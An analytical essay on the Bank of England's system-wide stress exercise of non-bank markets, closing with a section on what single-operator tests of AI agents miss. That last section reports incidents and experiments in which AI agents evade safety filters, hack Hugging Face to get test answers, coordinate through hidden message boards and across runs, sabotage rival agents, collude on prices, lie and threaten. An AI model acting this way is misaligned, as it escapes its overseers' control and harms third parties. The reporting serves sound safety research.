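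No firm could pass or fail, and the Bank promised to publish nothing about individual firms. This probably made the answers more honest. It is useful to know that a bank would refuse to renew a client's loan, but the bank would be less willing to admit this if the client could read it in a newspaper. It was also easier to let participants help design the scenario, since they had no pass mark to lower. But because individual firms' answers are unpublished, outsiders can't check them. The Bank removed the numbers from the axes of one chart to keep firms anonymous, and left hedge funds' figures out of another because so few had answered.

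### From 50 firms to a whole market

To estimate the effect on a whole market, the Bank had to include the firms that had not taken part. The simplest assumption is that they behave like the participants. If participants make up 90% of a market and sell £9 billion of bonds, the other firms would sell £1 billion, for a total of £10 billion. If the other firms instead sell at twice that rate, the total is only slightly higher, at £11 billion. The assumption matters much more when participants make up only half the market, because if they sell £5 billion, the total could be £10 billion or £15 billion.

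When scaling up its sample's results to the whole market, the Bank used trading records, regulatory returns and other data to correct for having too many large firms. The hardest judgement was how pension schemes would react to requests for money from their LDI managers. The managers in the sample covered nearly the whole LDI market and could report how much they would request, but the money would come from a great many schemes outside the exercise. The Bank estimated those schemes' reactions from the Pensions Regulator's data, what the LDI managers knew about their clients, and conversations with the industry.

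Some other steps were rougher. When pension schemes withdraw money from corporate bond funds, the funds can sell sterling or foreign bonds. The Bank assumed that about half of the bonds sold would be sterling, partly because of what had happened in September 2022. It called its scaled figures for foreign asset sales highly approximate. Where firms expected larger margin calls than the clearing houses did, the Bank used the firms' figures in its totals, which makes the need for cash look greater.

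### Round 2: feeding the answers back

The Bank of England's *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario* (2023) had already explained how a second round might work. If firms' combined sales were large enough, the Bank could make the price falls worse. If non-banks were counting on loans that banks would not make, the Bank could make those loans unavailable in the second round.

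In the spring and summer of 2024, the Bank revised the scenario using participants' first answers. Those answers suggested heavy selling of corporate bonds, so the Bank widened credit spreads further. They also suggested that repo would be harder to get, so the Bank tightened repo conditions. It also made the derivatives that firms use to limit their risks less available. It then asked participants whether they would change their plans, such as by selling more bonds or by buying some at the lower price.

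The regulators also met firms to discuss the first round. They told some firms that they might have misjudged what others would do, and asked why their plans differed from what they had done in earlier crises. These conversations helped to correct misunderstandings, but they also gave firms warning that they would not get in a real crisis. A fund that learns from the Bank of England that its lenders will probably refuse to lend has time to work out an alternative, whereas in September 2022 it would have found out on the day. The answers in round 2 may therefore be more orderly than real behaviour would be.

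Two rounds are enough if the feedback between firms is weak. In the earlier example of five leveraged firms, amplification came to 2.67%. The firms' answers to the first fall would show the regulator a further drop of 1.6%, and their answers to that drop would show another 0.64%. Two rounds therefore reveal 2.24 of the 2.67, or 84%. With ten firms, amplification is 16% and two rounds reveal only 5.76, or 36%. In general, n rounds reveal a share of

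1 − gⁿ

where g is the strength of the feedback, as before. A regulator can also compare the two drops to estimate g and work out the rest, though this fails if a later drop pushes firms over a limit that the earlier ones did not reach.

In the corporate bond market, sell orders still exceeded purchases at the end of round 2, and the Bank concluded that prices would have to fall further. It didn't establish how far, but a third round might have. The Bank found no sign that lower prices would trigger large new waves of selling, so many more rounds would probably have added little in that market. Each round also took months. Firms had about two months to answer the first, and the Bank needed several more to analyse the replies and prepare the second.

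The Bank made several conditions worse at once, so it could not always tell which of them had changed a firm's answer in round 2. It dealt with this partly by asking separate "what if" questions. It asked banks which clients would lose out if they cut their gilt repo lending to clients by 15%. It asked hedge funds what would happen if haircuts rose further or if they lost a tenth of their repo on US government bonds. Insurers had to say what they would do if they had entered the crisis already close to their own risk limits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024), published in June while round 2 was under way, described the round's purpose as testing the assumptions behind firms' actions.

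These questions showed which results were fragile, but the questions varied by sector, and the Bank did not send the new answers around the whole system again. If banks cut repo by 15%, hedge funds might sell gilts, and lower gilt prices might lead to margin calls at pension funds. Following that chain to the end would have taken another full round for each question.

### The starting date

All participants used their balance sheets from 31 October 2023. A common date lets the Bank add the answers together. If a fund reported its October holdings and then sold bonds to a firm that reported its December holdings, the Bank could count those bonds twice.

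But firms' positions later changed. On that date, hedge funds as a group lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, and they stood to gain if gilt prices fell. By November 2024 they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank of England estimated that if a similar shock had struck in October 2024 and banks had cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might have sold up to £5 billion more gilts. That would have more than doubled the gilt sales in the exercise, even if every firm had made decisions in the same way.

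The timing of the exercise also favoured the banks. Some had stronger capital than usual and said they might have been more defensive if they had just paid out money to shareholders. LDI funds and money market funds held more in reserve than the rules required, but they could choose to hold less in future. The Bank therefore plans to update its findings from time to time, and it expects the figures to go out of date much sooner than the lessons about behaviour.

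### What the Bank warned against

In its final report, the Bank says the results are most useful for understanding how firms react to stress and to one another. It says they are not a forecast, and advises against using them to predict the precise effects of a similar real-world shock or to settle detailed questions about a particular firm.

The results also do not show that the banks are safe. Two weeks is long enough for margin calls and bond sales, but too short for a recession to lead to unpaid loans. The Bank therefore left out large credit losses and looked only at how uncertainty at the start of a crisis would affect banks' services to non-banks. The scenario also put little pressure on ordinary companies. In March 2020, many of them drew on their bank credit lines and took cash out of money market funds. If they had done so in the scenario, both banks and funds would have been under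 more strain.

Other simplifications made the calculations possible. Yields on short-term and long-term bonds all rise by the same amount, which does not always happen in a real shock. The scenario also leaves out computer failures and other operational incidents. When the Bank asked firms what might go wrong, they most often named IT systems, internal processes and outside suppliers. Several also worried that a surge in trading could overwhelm the outside companies that many asset managers now share to process their trades. But most firms did not expect such problems to cost them much and generally did not estimate the losses, so the totals largely assume that payments and trades go through on time.

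## What the exercise found about firms' reactions to one another

Over the ten days of the SWES scenario, non-banks had to find about £101 billion, of which £94 billion was to meet margin calls and £7 billion was to pay investors who withdrew money from funds. These figures come from the Bank of England's final report and include its estimates for firms that did not take part.

### How non-banks met the margin calls

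Variation margin covers a loss that has already happened. If a pension fund's derivative loses £1 million today, the fund has to hand over £1 million. Initial margin is a deposit against losses that could arise if one side defaults and the other needs several days to close the position. Variation margin made up about £86 billion of the margin calls and initial margin about £8 billion.

Pension schemes and LDI funds faced £81 billion of the calls and insurers £11 billion. Hedge funds paid only about £2 billion net. They lost 0.6% of their value on average, though some made large gains and others large losses.

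| How non-banks met the £101 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Handing over bonds and other securities as collateral | £80 billion |
| Withdrawing money from money market funds | £9 billion |
| Borrowing through repo against assets they owned | £6 billion |
| Using cash | £3 billion |
| Other actions | £3 billion |

A fund that can hand over a gilt doesn't have to sell it, so most of the £101 billion put no direct pressure on prices. In earlier crises, firms paid a larger share of their margin calls in cash. Many insurers have since renegotiated their contracts with banks so that they can hand over corporate bonds too, and in the exercise they met about 30% of their calls that way. But banks have to keep revaluing the bonds and ask for more when prices fall, and the two sides may disagree about which bonds are acceptable.

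### Why healthy funds still caused sales

Several LDI funds nearly ran out of collateral in September 2022, but none did in the SWES. Regulators now expect these funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of around 250 basis points, and yields rose by 115 basis points in the scenario.

Most managers follow a stricter rule of their own, based on each fund's headroom, which is the rise in yields that would use up its collateral. If headroom drops below 300 basis points, the manager asks the pension schemes invested in the fund for enough money to restore it to about 350 to 370 basis points within one or two weeks.

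A fund that starts with 360 basis points of headroom has 245 left after yields rise by 115. It could survive the same shock twice more, but because its headroom is below 300, it asks for money while the crisis is still going on. The Bank estimated that these requests came to £16.5 billion across the sector.

Pension schemes were keen to pay their LDI funds because a fund that doesn't get its money within about a week sells gilts to reduce its leverage, and the scheme loses part of its hedge. To raise the money, schemes withdrew from money market funds, corporate bond funds, and funds that hold asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans such as mortgages and car loans. The withdrawals forced corporate bond funds to sell about £7 billion of assets. Schemes took roughly another £5 billion out of the asset-backed funds.

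Most schemes in pooled funds have agreed a waterfall with their LDI manager in advance. These agreements fixed the delays that made 2022 dangerous, but they leave managers little freedom to stop selling when prices are low. Many schemes also have similar waterfalls, so their sales coincide.

The reforms that followed the 2022 crisis therefore moved some of the pressure from gilts to corporate bonds. LDI and pension funds sold only about £1.5 billion of gilts in the SWES, compared with about £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. But if a firm refills its buffer immediately after using it, the buffer protects the firm more than it protects the market. The same was true of banks' capital buffers in the simulations by Farmer and colleagues.

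Some firms sold even though they weren't short of cash. A few insurers sold bonds that they thought rating agencies might downgrade, and some firms sold just because the outlook was uncertain. Several hedge funds cut their positions because their risk limits depend on volatility. Suppose a fund limits a position's potential loss on a bad day to £5 million. If a bad day means a fall of 1%, the fund can hold £500 million. If volatility doubles and a bad day means a fall of 2%, it can hold only £250 million, even if it has made money so far.

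Firms usually base such limits on prices from recent years, which currently include the crises of 2020 and 2022. As those years drop out of the data, limits at many firms could loosen at the same time, then tighten together in the next crisis.

### Gilts: enough buyers, but only just

Non-banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts after the shock. Banks bought £2.2 billion for their own hedging and trading, and hedge funds bought £0.9 billion. That left roughly £1.6 billion, which banks bought as market makers. Gilt prices stabilised after the initial fall.

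Market makers were willing to hold only a limited amount of gilts before demanding a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, and the sales used up 70% of that limit. Further sales of just £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest, in a market that traded about £12 billion a day in 2022.

The result also depended on derivatives. A bank that buys a gilt from a client usually hedges with a swap or a futures contract that gains value if the gilt loses value. In the scenario, these contracts became moderately harder to get. The Bank calculated that if they had become much harder to get, the amount of gilts market makers were willing to hold would have fallen by almost half, and the same gilt sales would have equalled 130% of that amount. Wider price gaps would not have fully restored it, because the banks would still have been unable to hedge their risk.

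The result also depended on pension schemes getting money to the LDI funds on time and on banks continuing to renew repo loans. Banks bought £2.2 billion of gilts for themselves, but that depended on the positions they happened to hold in October 2023. Without those purchases, gilt sales would have exceeded what market makers were willing to buy. The Bank's conclusion that the gilt market has become more resilient since 2022 seems right, given how much less LDI funds now borrow, but the exercise doesn't show that the market could withstand a somewhat larger shock.

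### Corporate bonds: buyers who come too late

The sterling corporate bond market did worse. Pension schemes and LDI funds wanted to sell about £4 billion of investment-grade bonds (those with higher credit ratings), insurers £1.5 billion, and banks and other funds about £1 billion each. Market makers were willing to hold around £4 billion in total, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Investors usually trade about £1 billion of these bonds a day.

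That left roughly £3 billion of bonds that firms wanted to sell quickly and nobody wanted to buy at the scenario's prices. The Bank calls this a "jump to illiquidity", where sellers can suddenly find few buyers except at much lower prices.

Some investors might have wanted to buy cheap bonds, but they needed weeks or months to do so. Funds don't like to keep spare cash because it lowers their returns in normal years. Investors also have to study the company that issued a bond to check that the price has fallen because others need cash, not because the company is in trouble. Some investors have handed their money to managers who lack the authority to seek out cheap bonds. Others would need to borrow first, at a time when banks are reluctant to lend.

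In round 2 the Bank told firms that prices had fallen further. Insurers and pension schemes then bought some more bonds in the second week, but almost all the sellers kept selling. The unsold amount fell only to about £2 billion.

The Bank looked for a self-feeding spiral like the one in 2022 and did not find one. The corporate bond market amplified the shock, but the feedback was weak because most sellers needed a fixed amount of cash. Suppose a pension scheme has to raise £95 million. If its bonds trade at their face value of 100, it sells bonds with a face value of £95 million. If the price drops to 95, it has to sell £100 million. The extra sales, about 5%, push prices down a little further, but the scheme still needs only £95 million. In 2022, by contrast, every fall in gilt prices increased the cash that LDI funds needed.

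Ten bad days in this market would probably do companies little harm. Companies usually start planning months before they need to refinance, so they can postpone selling new bonds, and the banks in the exercise didn't expect to cut lending to them by much. The Bank worried more about repeated disruptions. Investors who have been unable to sell their bonds may demand higher interest next time, and companies may start to borrow in other currencies, which would make the sterling market even smaller.

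### Repo: loans renewed but rarely extended

Banks were willing to renew expiring gilt repo loans for almost all participating clients, but would have increased lending to fewer than 20% of them. They also raised haircuts, often doubling them within a few days.

In the scenario, the banks had enough money. They had room on their balance sheets and borrowed £20 billion from the Bank of England's regular facilities. But a hedge fund had just defaulted, and the banks weren't sure which client might be next. Caution made sense for each bank, but together they made cash harder for everyone else to get.

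This did limited damage in the SWES, mainly because non-banks asked for little extra repo. Most of those that asked got it from a few willing banks. The others could use their own cash or withdraw from money market funds. Participants could also have coped with doubled haircuts without cutting their positions much.

A deeper cut in repo lending would have caused more trouble. When the Bank asked banks how they would reduce their gilt repo lending to clients by 15%, their answers implied that hedge funds would lose about 30% of their gilt repo borrowing. Many LDI managers said they would have to sell the gilts securing their loans if banks refused to renew those loans as they expired.

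### What firms wrongly expected of one another

The main mismatch between what firms expected and what their counterparties would have done was in repo. More than half of the participating fund managers treated extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. Over a third of these managers, or at least one in six of all the fund managers, had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have granted extra repo. Most would also have been refused by the majority of their own banks.

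A fund manager would struggle to discover alone that its assumption about repo is wrong, because its own records contain no evidence of the error. The manager could ask the banks, but a bank has a commercial reason to sound helpful, and it can change its mind if it hasn't promised the money. The Bank of England asked in confidence and could add up the refusals across all the banks.

The estimate still relies on what banks said they would do if clients asked, and a few might lend to a valued client after all. But banks would probably refuse more often if smaller funds asked.

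A second mismatch was between forecasts of initial margin. Clearing members, the firms that trade directly with a clearing house, forecast how much more initial margin it would demand, and the clearing houses made their own forecasts. The median clearing member's forecast was nine times the clearing house's, and some were more than twenty times as high.

Many clearing members based their estimates on how much margin had gone up in past crises. Between late February and mid-March 2020, for example, the total held by clearing houses worldwide rose by 40%. But clearing houses set initial margin using models based on several years of prices, which now included 2020 and 2022, so they were already collecting enough to cover a shock much like the one in the SWES. They estimated that their extra calls over the ten days came to less than 5% of the margin they already held.

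This mistake was harmless, because firms prepared for larger margin calls than they would have faced. After a few calm years, they could instead underestimate the increase. The models would set margin lower before a crisis and raise it more sharply during one, while firms that looked back at the calm years would expect only a small increase. The £8 billion of initial margin in the Bank's totals is based on the firms' forecasts, so it is probably too high for this scenario.

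Fund managers also had trouble forecasting withdrawals. Money market funds' predictions ranged from no net outflow to outflows well above any in the past. Forecasting is difficult partly because withdrawn cash can return to the sector. A pension scheme may withdraw cash from a money market fund to pay its LDI fund, which may then put the cash back into a money market fund. To predict the net effect, a manager would need to know both the scheme's plans and the LDI fund's. In the exercise, withdrawals from the worst-hit money market funds were about 8% to 9% of their assets, which the funds could pay from maturing loans.

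Firms predicted one another well where the rules were simple or written down. Variation margin follows directly from the change in price, so both sides usually arrived at similar figures. Pension schemes and LDI managers also mostly agreed on what would happen, because they had signed contracts about it. The large errors came where the outcome depended on another firm's judgement or on a model that others couldn't easily reproduce.

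### How hedge funds reversed their positions

Some of the reassuring results were out of date before the Bank published them. In the exercise, hedge funds bought gilts to take their profits, which helped the market. Within a year they had switched from net lenders to large net borrowers in gilt repo. The Bank estimated that a shock in October 2024 would have led to extra gilt sales, which could have used up all of the market makers' remaining capacity. Prices might then have had to fall further to attract buyers.

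The borrowing kept growing and reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes* reported that a small number of hedge funds accounted for more than 90% of the net borrowing. A few banks refusing to lend to a few funds could therefore affect the whole gilt market, which was not true on the date the SWES used.

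These positions came under some strain after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026. Hedge funds cut their leverage significantly, but the gilt market absorbed the moves without notable disruption, according to the Bank of England's *Gilt edged resilience*. This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the earlier warning, because the warning assumed that banks would cut their lending, and in 2026 the repo market held up. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank judged that hedge funds' net repo borrowing had fallen somewhat since July, though their leverage was still high by historical standards.

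### What regulators did next

The Bank of England can now lend directly to some non-banks in a crisis through its Contingent NBFI Repo Facility (NBFI stands for non-bank financial institution). The SWES supported the case for this facility but did not prompt it. Work on it had begun by September 2023, according to the Bank's *Contingent NBFI Repo Facility (CNRF)* (2024), before firms had received the scenario. The Bank opened it for applications in January 2025. Insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds can apply, but hedge funds can't. Applicants also need at least £2 billion in gilts, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Bank of England opens Contingent NBFI Repo Facility for applications*.

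In September 2022 the Bank had to buy gilts. With the new facility, it could lend cash against them, so a pension scheme could pay its margin calls without selling. Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden explained in a speech reported by Insurance Journal (2024) that the Bank plans to keep borrowers' names secret because firms might otherwise avoid the facility for fear of looking weak. Pension funds were still slow to sign up. Risk.net's *Pension funds hesitate over BoE’s buy-side repo facility* attributes this to the paperwork and to many funds now borrowing less.

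The facility also wouldn't solve every problem from the exercise. The Bank will activate it only when the gilt market is in severe trouble. In the SWES the gilt market kept working while corporate bonds became hard to sell, so the facility would probably have stayed closed.

Reform of the gilt repo market follows more directly from the findings. The Bank has been considering two main changes. One is to send more repo through clearing houses. A bank that lends this way doesn't have to worry about a particular hedge fund defaulting, because the clearing house guarantees the loan. Most banks in the SWES said they would be more likely to keep lending to funds that used central clearing. But clearing only helps if someone is still willing to lend, and a clearing house can't replace banks that run short of cash themselves.

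The other change is a minimum haircut. With a 2% haircut, a fund can buy £100 of gilts with £2 of its own money, a leverage of 50, while a 4% haircut limits its leverage to 25. If banks always applied a 4% haircut, funds would borrow less in good years, and banks would have less reason to raise haircuts suddenly in bad ones. In the SWES, banks that already set cautious haircuts were less likely to raise them.

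Traders and hedge funds supported the aim of a more resilient market but told the Bank that its two central proposals would be unworkable and would "concentrate risks", according to City AM's *Bond traders*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund industry warns BoE repo reforms could increase market stress* reported that the hedge fund industry repeated the warning in October 2026. These firms have an interest in cheap borrowing, but their concern about clearing is reasonable, since trouble at a clearing house that handles most of a market can affect everyone.

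The Bank has made some concessions. It will not simply copy the American rules that require central clearing for US government bonds, and it would apply any minimum haircut to a fund's whole portfolio (Pielichata, *We won’t copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK*, 2026). Applying the haircut this way matters to a fund that owns one gilt and has bet against a very similar one, because the two positions together are much less risky than either alone. The Bank expects to set out its preferred package in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market*, 2026), more than two years after it published the SWES results.

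Other regulators have worked on giving firms the information they lacked. The Pensions Regulator said it would improve its data collection, according to mallowstreet's *TPR to improve data collection as BoE warns of vulnerabilities*. The aim is to find out which assets pension schemes plan to sell in a crisis, so that schemes can see whether others have the same plan. In January 2025 the Basel Committee and two other global standard-setters published final proposals that would make clearing houses explain how they calculate initial margin and offer better tools for predicting it, according to PostTrade 360. Better tools could remove much of the ninefold gap in the forecasts without another system-wide exercise.

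### What firms could change in their own tests

The Bank asked firms to revise their own stress tests and crisis plans in light of the results. A fund should consider what happens if its banks refuse to lend more, or even to renew existing loans. A pension scheme that plans to raise cash by selling corporate bonds should consider that many others may try to sell them on the same day.

Some participants already had protections of this kind, such as repo agreements with several banks, spare collateral, or access to a clearing house. Others had brought outsourced work back in-house to depend less on busy suppliers. Firms rarely publish their internal stress tests, so outsiders can't easily tell how many have changed them since the exercise. A fund can now test itself with a more cautious assumption about repo, but that assumption will still be a guess about what its banks would do.

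## What tests of a single operator's AI agents leave out

A company that tests its AI agents can study them in as much detail as it likes, but it has to guess how everyone else's agents would behave, just as a fund manager has to guess what the banks would do.

### What developers and institutes test now

The most detailed public accounts of testing are system cards, the reports that AI developers publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is nearly 200 pages long. Its capability tests measure what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Its misuse tests check whether the model helps people who ask for something harmful. Other tests look for misbehaviour that nobody asked for, such as misleading users. Anthropic also monitored the model when it was used inside the company, and caught it occasionally trying to get around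 safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored.

The card also covers teams of agents. Five or ten copies of Opus 5 worked on one task and messaged one another, with one copy leading. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, about 3 percentage points more than the best single agent, and worked several times faster. But every member had the same tools and task. The test measures how well a team divides up work and doesn't cover agents with different goals.

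Other developers and governments run similar tests. OpenAI checked how GPT-6 Astra, its September model, handles harmful requests when working as an agent, including requests to help commit fraud. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for risks in frontier models before their public release. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. Institutes from several countries have also jointly tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks.

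| Kind of test | Whom the agent meets | Do other organisations' own agents take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tasks and software that the tester has chosen | No |
| Misuse | Real or simulated people who ask for harmful help | No |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in web pages or files) | Text planted by the tester or hired attackers | No |
| Misbehaviour | Simulated users, or the developer's own staff | No |
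| Teams | Copies of the same model | No |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Rival AI-run businesses in a simulation | No, the tester sets up the rivals |

In August, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) found that system cards included only one test of interacting agents apart from the basic ones for Opus 5. That test was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses. Developers may have added more tests since. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, has a section headed "The Anti-Swarm".

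Operators get similar advice from governments. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), an Australian government summary, distinguishes agents inside one organisation, agents of organisations that can agree on rules, and agents that meet unfamiliar agents on the open web. It advises companies to test their own agents together as a system, which covers only the first group. The summary is based on Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). The Australian AI Safety Institute, which published that research, warned that interactions across organisations create risks that no single organisation can fully see or manage.

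Hammond and colleagues mapped these risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The summary in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* lists three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. To predict any of these failures, a tester would want to know what other operators have told their agents to do, how many agents rely on the same model or service, and what the other agents would do in a shortage, but a company that tests alone has none of this information.

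### Other operators' instructions and limits

AI agents with reasonable instructions can end up fighting if those instructions conflict. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model shared a server that ran a Python program. Each copy had to rewrite the program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each of several models.

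Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down one another's programs. One agent planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that a rival's script would not shut it down. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

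If Anthropic had tested one agent alone on the server, the agent would have had no others to fight and would probably have rewritten the program as instructed. The setting was extreme because each of the three agents could lock the others out of the server, which competing companies would rarely allow. But companies' agents can get in one another's way without sharing a server, for example if two of them try to book the last delivery slot.

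An agent can also pass a test with copies of itself and fail with other agents. In a collective-risk game, players pay into a common pot, and if the pot misses its target, all of them may lose what they have left. Suppose five copies of an agent need to collect 100 over ten rounds, and each pays exactly its fair share of 2 per round. They reach the target and pass the test. But if one of them is replaced by an agent that stops paying in the last round, the group collects 98 and fails. Had all five been paying 2.1 until then, the group would still have collected 102.9. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found that when language models played the game, one partner that stopped paying in the last round often caused a group of exact fair-share players to miss the target, while groups that overpaid could absorb the shortfall.

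The share of uncooperative agents matters too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested strategies from three small models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in three games where cooperation benefits the group but selfish players can exploit it. For all three models, the group's welfare collapsed as the share of selfish agents grew, but at different speeds, and no model was the most robust in every game. Google's held up best when players paid into a common fund, and Anthropic's did best in the collective-risk game. An operator would therefore need to know which models the other agents use as well as how selfish their instructions are. The games offered only two choices per turn and the strategies were fixed, so the study is better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is.

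The way another company's system introduces the agents to one another could also change how they behave. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, giving each group a common objective. When the agents were told which family each of them belonged to, they split into factions by family, although they gained nothing by it.

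### How many agents share a model or a service

When 30 agents built on the same model started a software project at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half built either a compiler or a program for rendering 3D scenes, even though they could have talked to one another and divided up the ideas. Duplicate compilers do little harm, but the same tendency could lead many companies' agents to turn to the same supplier on the same morning.

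Using models from different developers only partly protects against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If both picked a wrong answer at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. The models agreed more often than they would by chance. Agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base model, but also between more accurate models. As developers improve their models, the remaining mistakes may become more alike.

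Testing one agent cannot measure this. Suppose 100 operators each run one agent, and each agent makes a certain costly mistake on 5% of days. On average, five agents make it each day, however similar or different they are. But similarity affects how bad the worst days are. If N agents each make the mistake with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, then the number of mistakes per day has a standard deviation of

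√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

| Correlation ρ between agents' mistakes | What each operator sees in its own test | Average mistakes per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 5 | 12.1 |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5 | 21.8 |

With identical agents, nothing goes wrong on 95% of days, and on the other 5% all 100 agents make the mistake. Every operator's test gives the same 5% error rate in all three cases. The values of ρ are illustrative, since the study of multiple-choice questions used a different measure.

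Real agents will probably be less alike than those in laboratories. Anthropic expects this because real agents have different backgrounds and not all of them will be Claude, though it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would. Experimenters often give every agent nearly the same prompt, which exaggerates the similarity. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) found that 92% of Claude agents, 95% of agents built on Amazon's Nova and all of those built on Meta's Llama belonged to the same behavioural type. But it did not vary the agents' personalities or preferences, and it acknowledges that this could explain the uniformity.

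An AI developer can count the operators that use its models, and a cloud provider can count its customers, but neither can see other companies' figures. The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. Surveys like the one the Bank runs with the FCA could count the agents that share a model, but measuring how similarly those agents behave requires giving them the same problem.

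### What others would do in a shortage

In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. An agent with the system to itself would have had little reason to send requests so often. As with the failed payments in the earlier example, the retries took up capacity that all the agents needed.

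The agents in *Same Method, Different Task* tended to hold back, although a cautious tester might build a simulation on the assumption that agents take as much as they can. In the experiment, 540 agents decided how much to extract from a resource, and some of them could go broke. For 141 of the agents, heavy extraction was the only way to stay solvent, and it left nobody else worse off. None of the 540 chose the maximum, and between 22% and 32% of the agents that had to stay solvent failed to. A tester who assumed that every agent would be greedy, or that every agent would be restrained, would have been badly wrong in one of these two experiments.

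Models also differ in how readily they share when they lose nothing by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without losing anything themselves, and the best strategy was to help unconditionally. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a high scorer, met the other agents' requests first. OpenAI's o3 often withheld help to use it in bargaining, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate". Both models are now old and their successors may behave differently, but an operator who relied on another company's agent for help would have needed to know which model it used.

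Small tests can mislead as well. In the study of hundreds of agents, the strategies that Google's model produced for using a shared resource worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. A developer that tested four agents could have concluded that it was safe to deploy hundreds.

Shortages are harder to prepare for than conflicting instructions, because an operator may not be able to predict from an agent's instructions how it will respond. An agent with permission to share computing capacity may keep it if it notices other agents hoarding, just as some banks in the SWES could have lent more but chose not to.

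### Incidents in 2026

The clearest real cases of agents influencing one another come from tests that went wrong. Anderson describes one that OpenAI researchers presented in a talk in August 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they used filenames in an internal software store as a hidden message board and shared ways of breaking in. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents later set it up again.

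On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine evaluation. There were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

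Testers usually treat each run as a separate observation. If agents in one run can leave messages for agents in the next, 122 attempts may provide much less independent evidence than they appear to.

But in each incident, the agents that coordinated all ran on one developer's models, in one organisation's test. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation, and both organisations had loosened their models' safeguards. The incidents show that agents can find ways to coordinate that their testers did not intend, but they are not evidence of how agents from different companies behave in ordinary use. They still led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

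### What one tester can find alone

Many group failures can occur even when all the agents come from one company. Anthropic had between three and eight agents play competing sellers, each aiming for the highest profit for itself. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found collusion-like behaviour that nobody had instructed, and concluded that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent it by themselves. These findings are a good reason to test agents in groups, but a developer can run such tests using only its own agents.

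In a further experiment, groups of four copies of an agent had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew something that the others didn't. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the groups' failure.

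Developers can also sometimes fix such problems on their own. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

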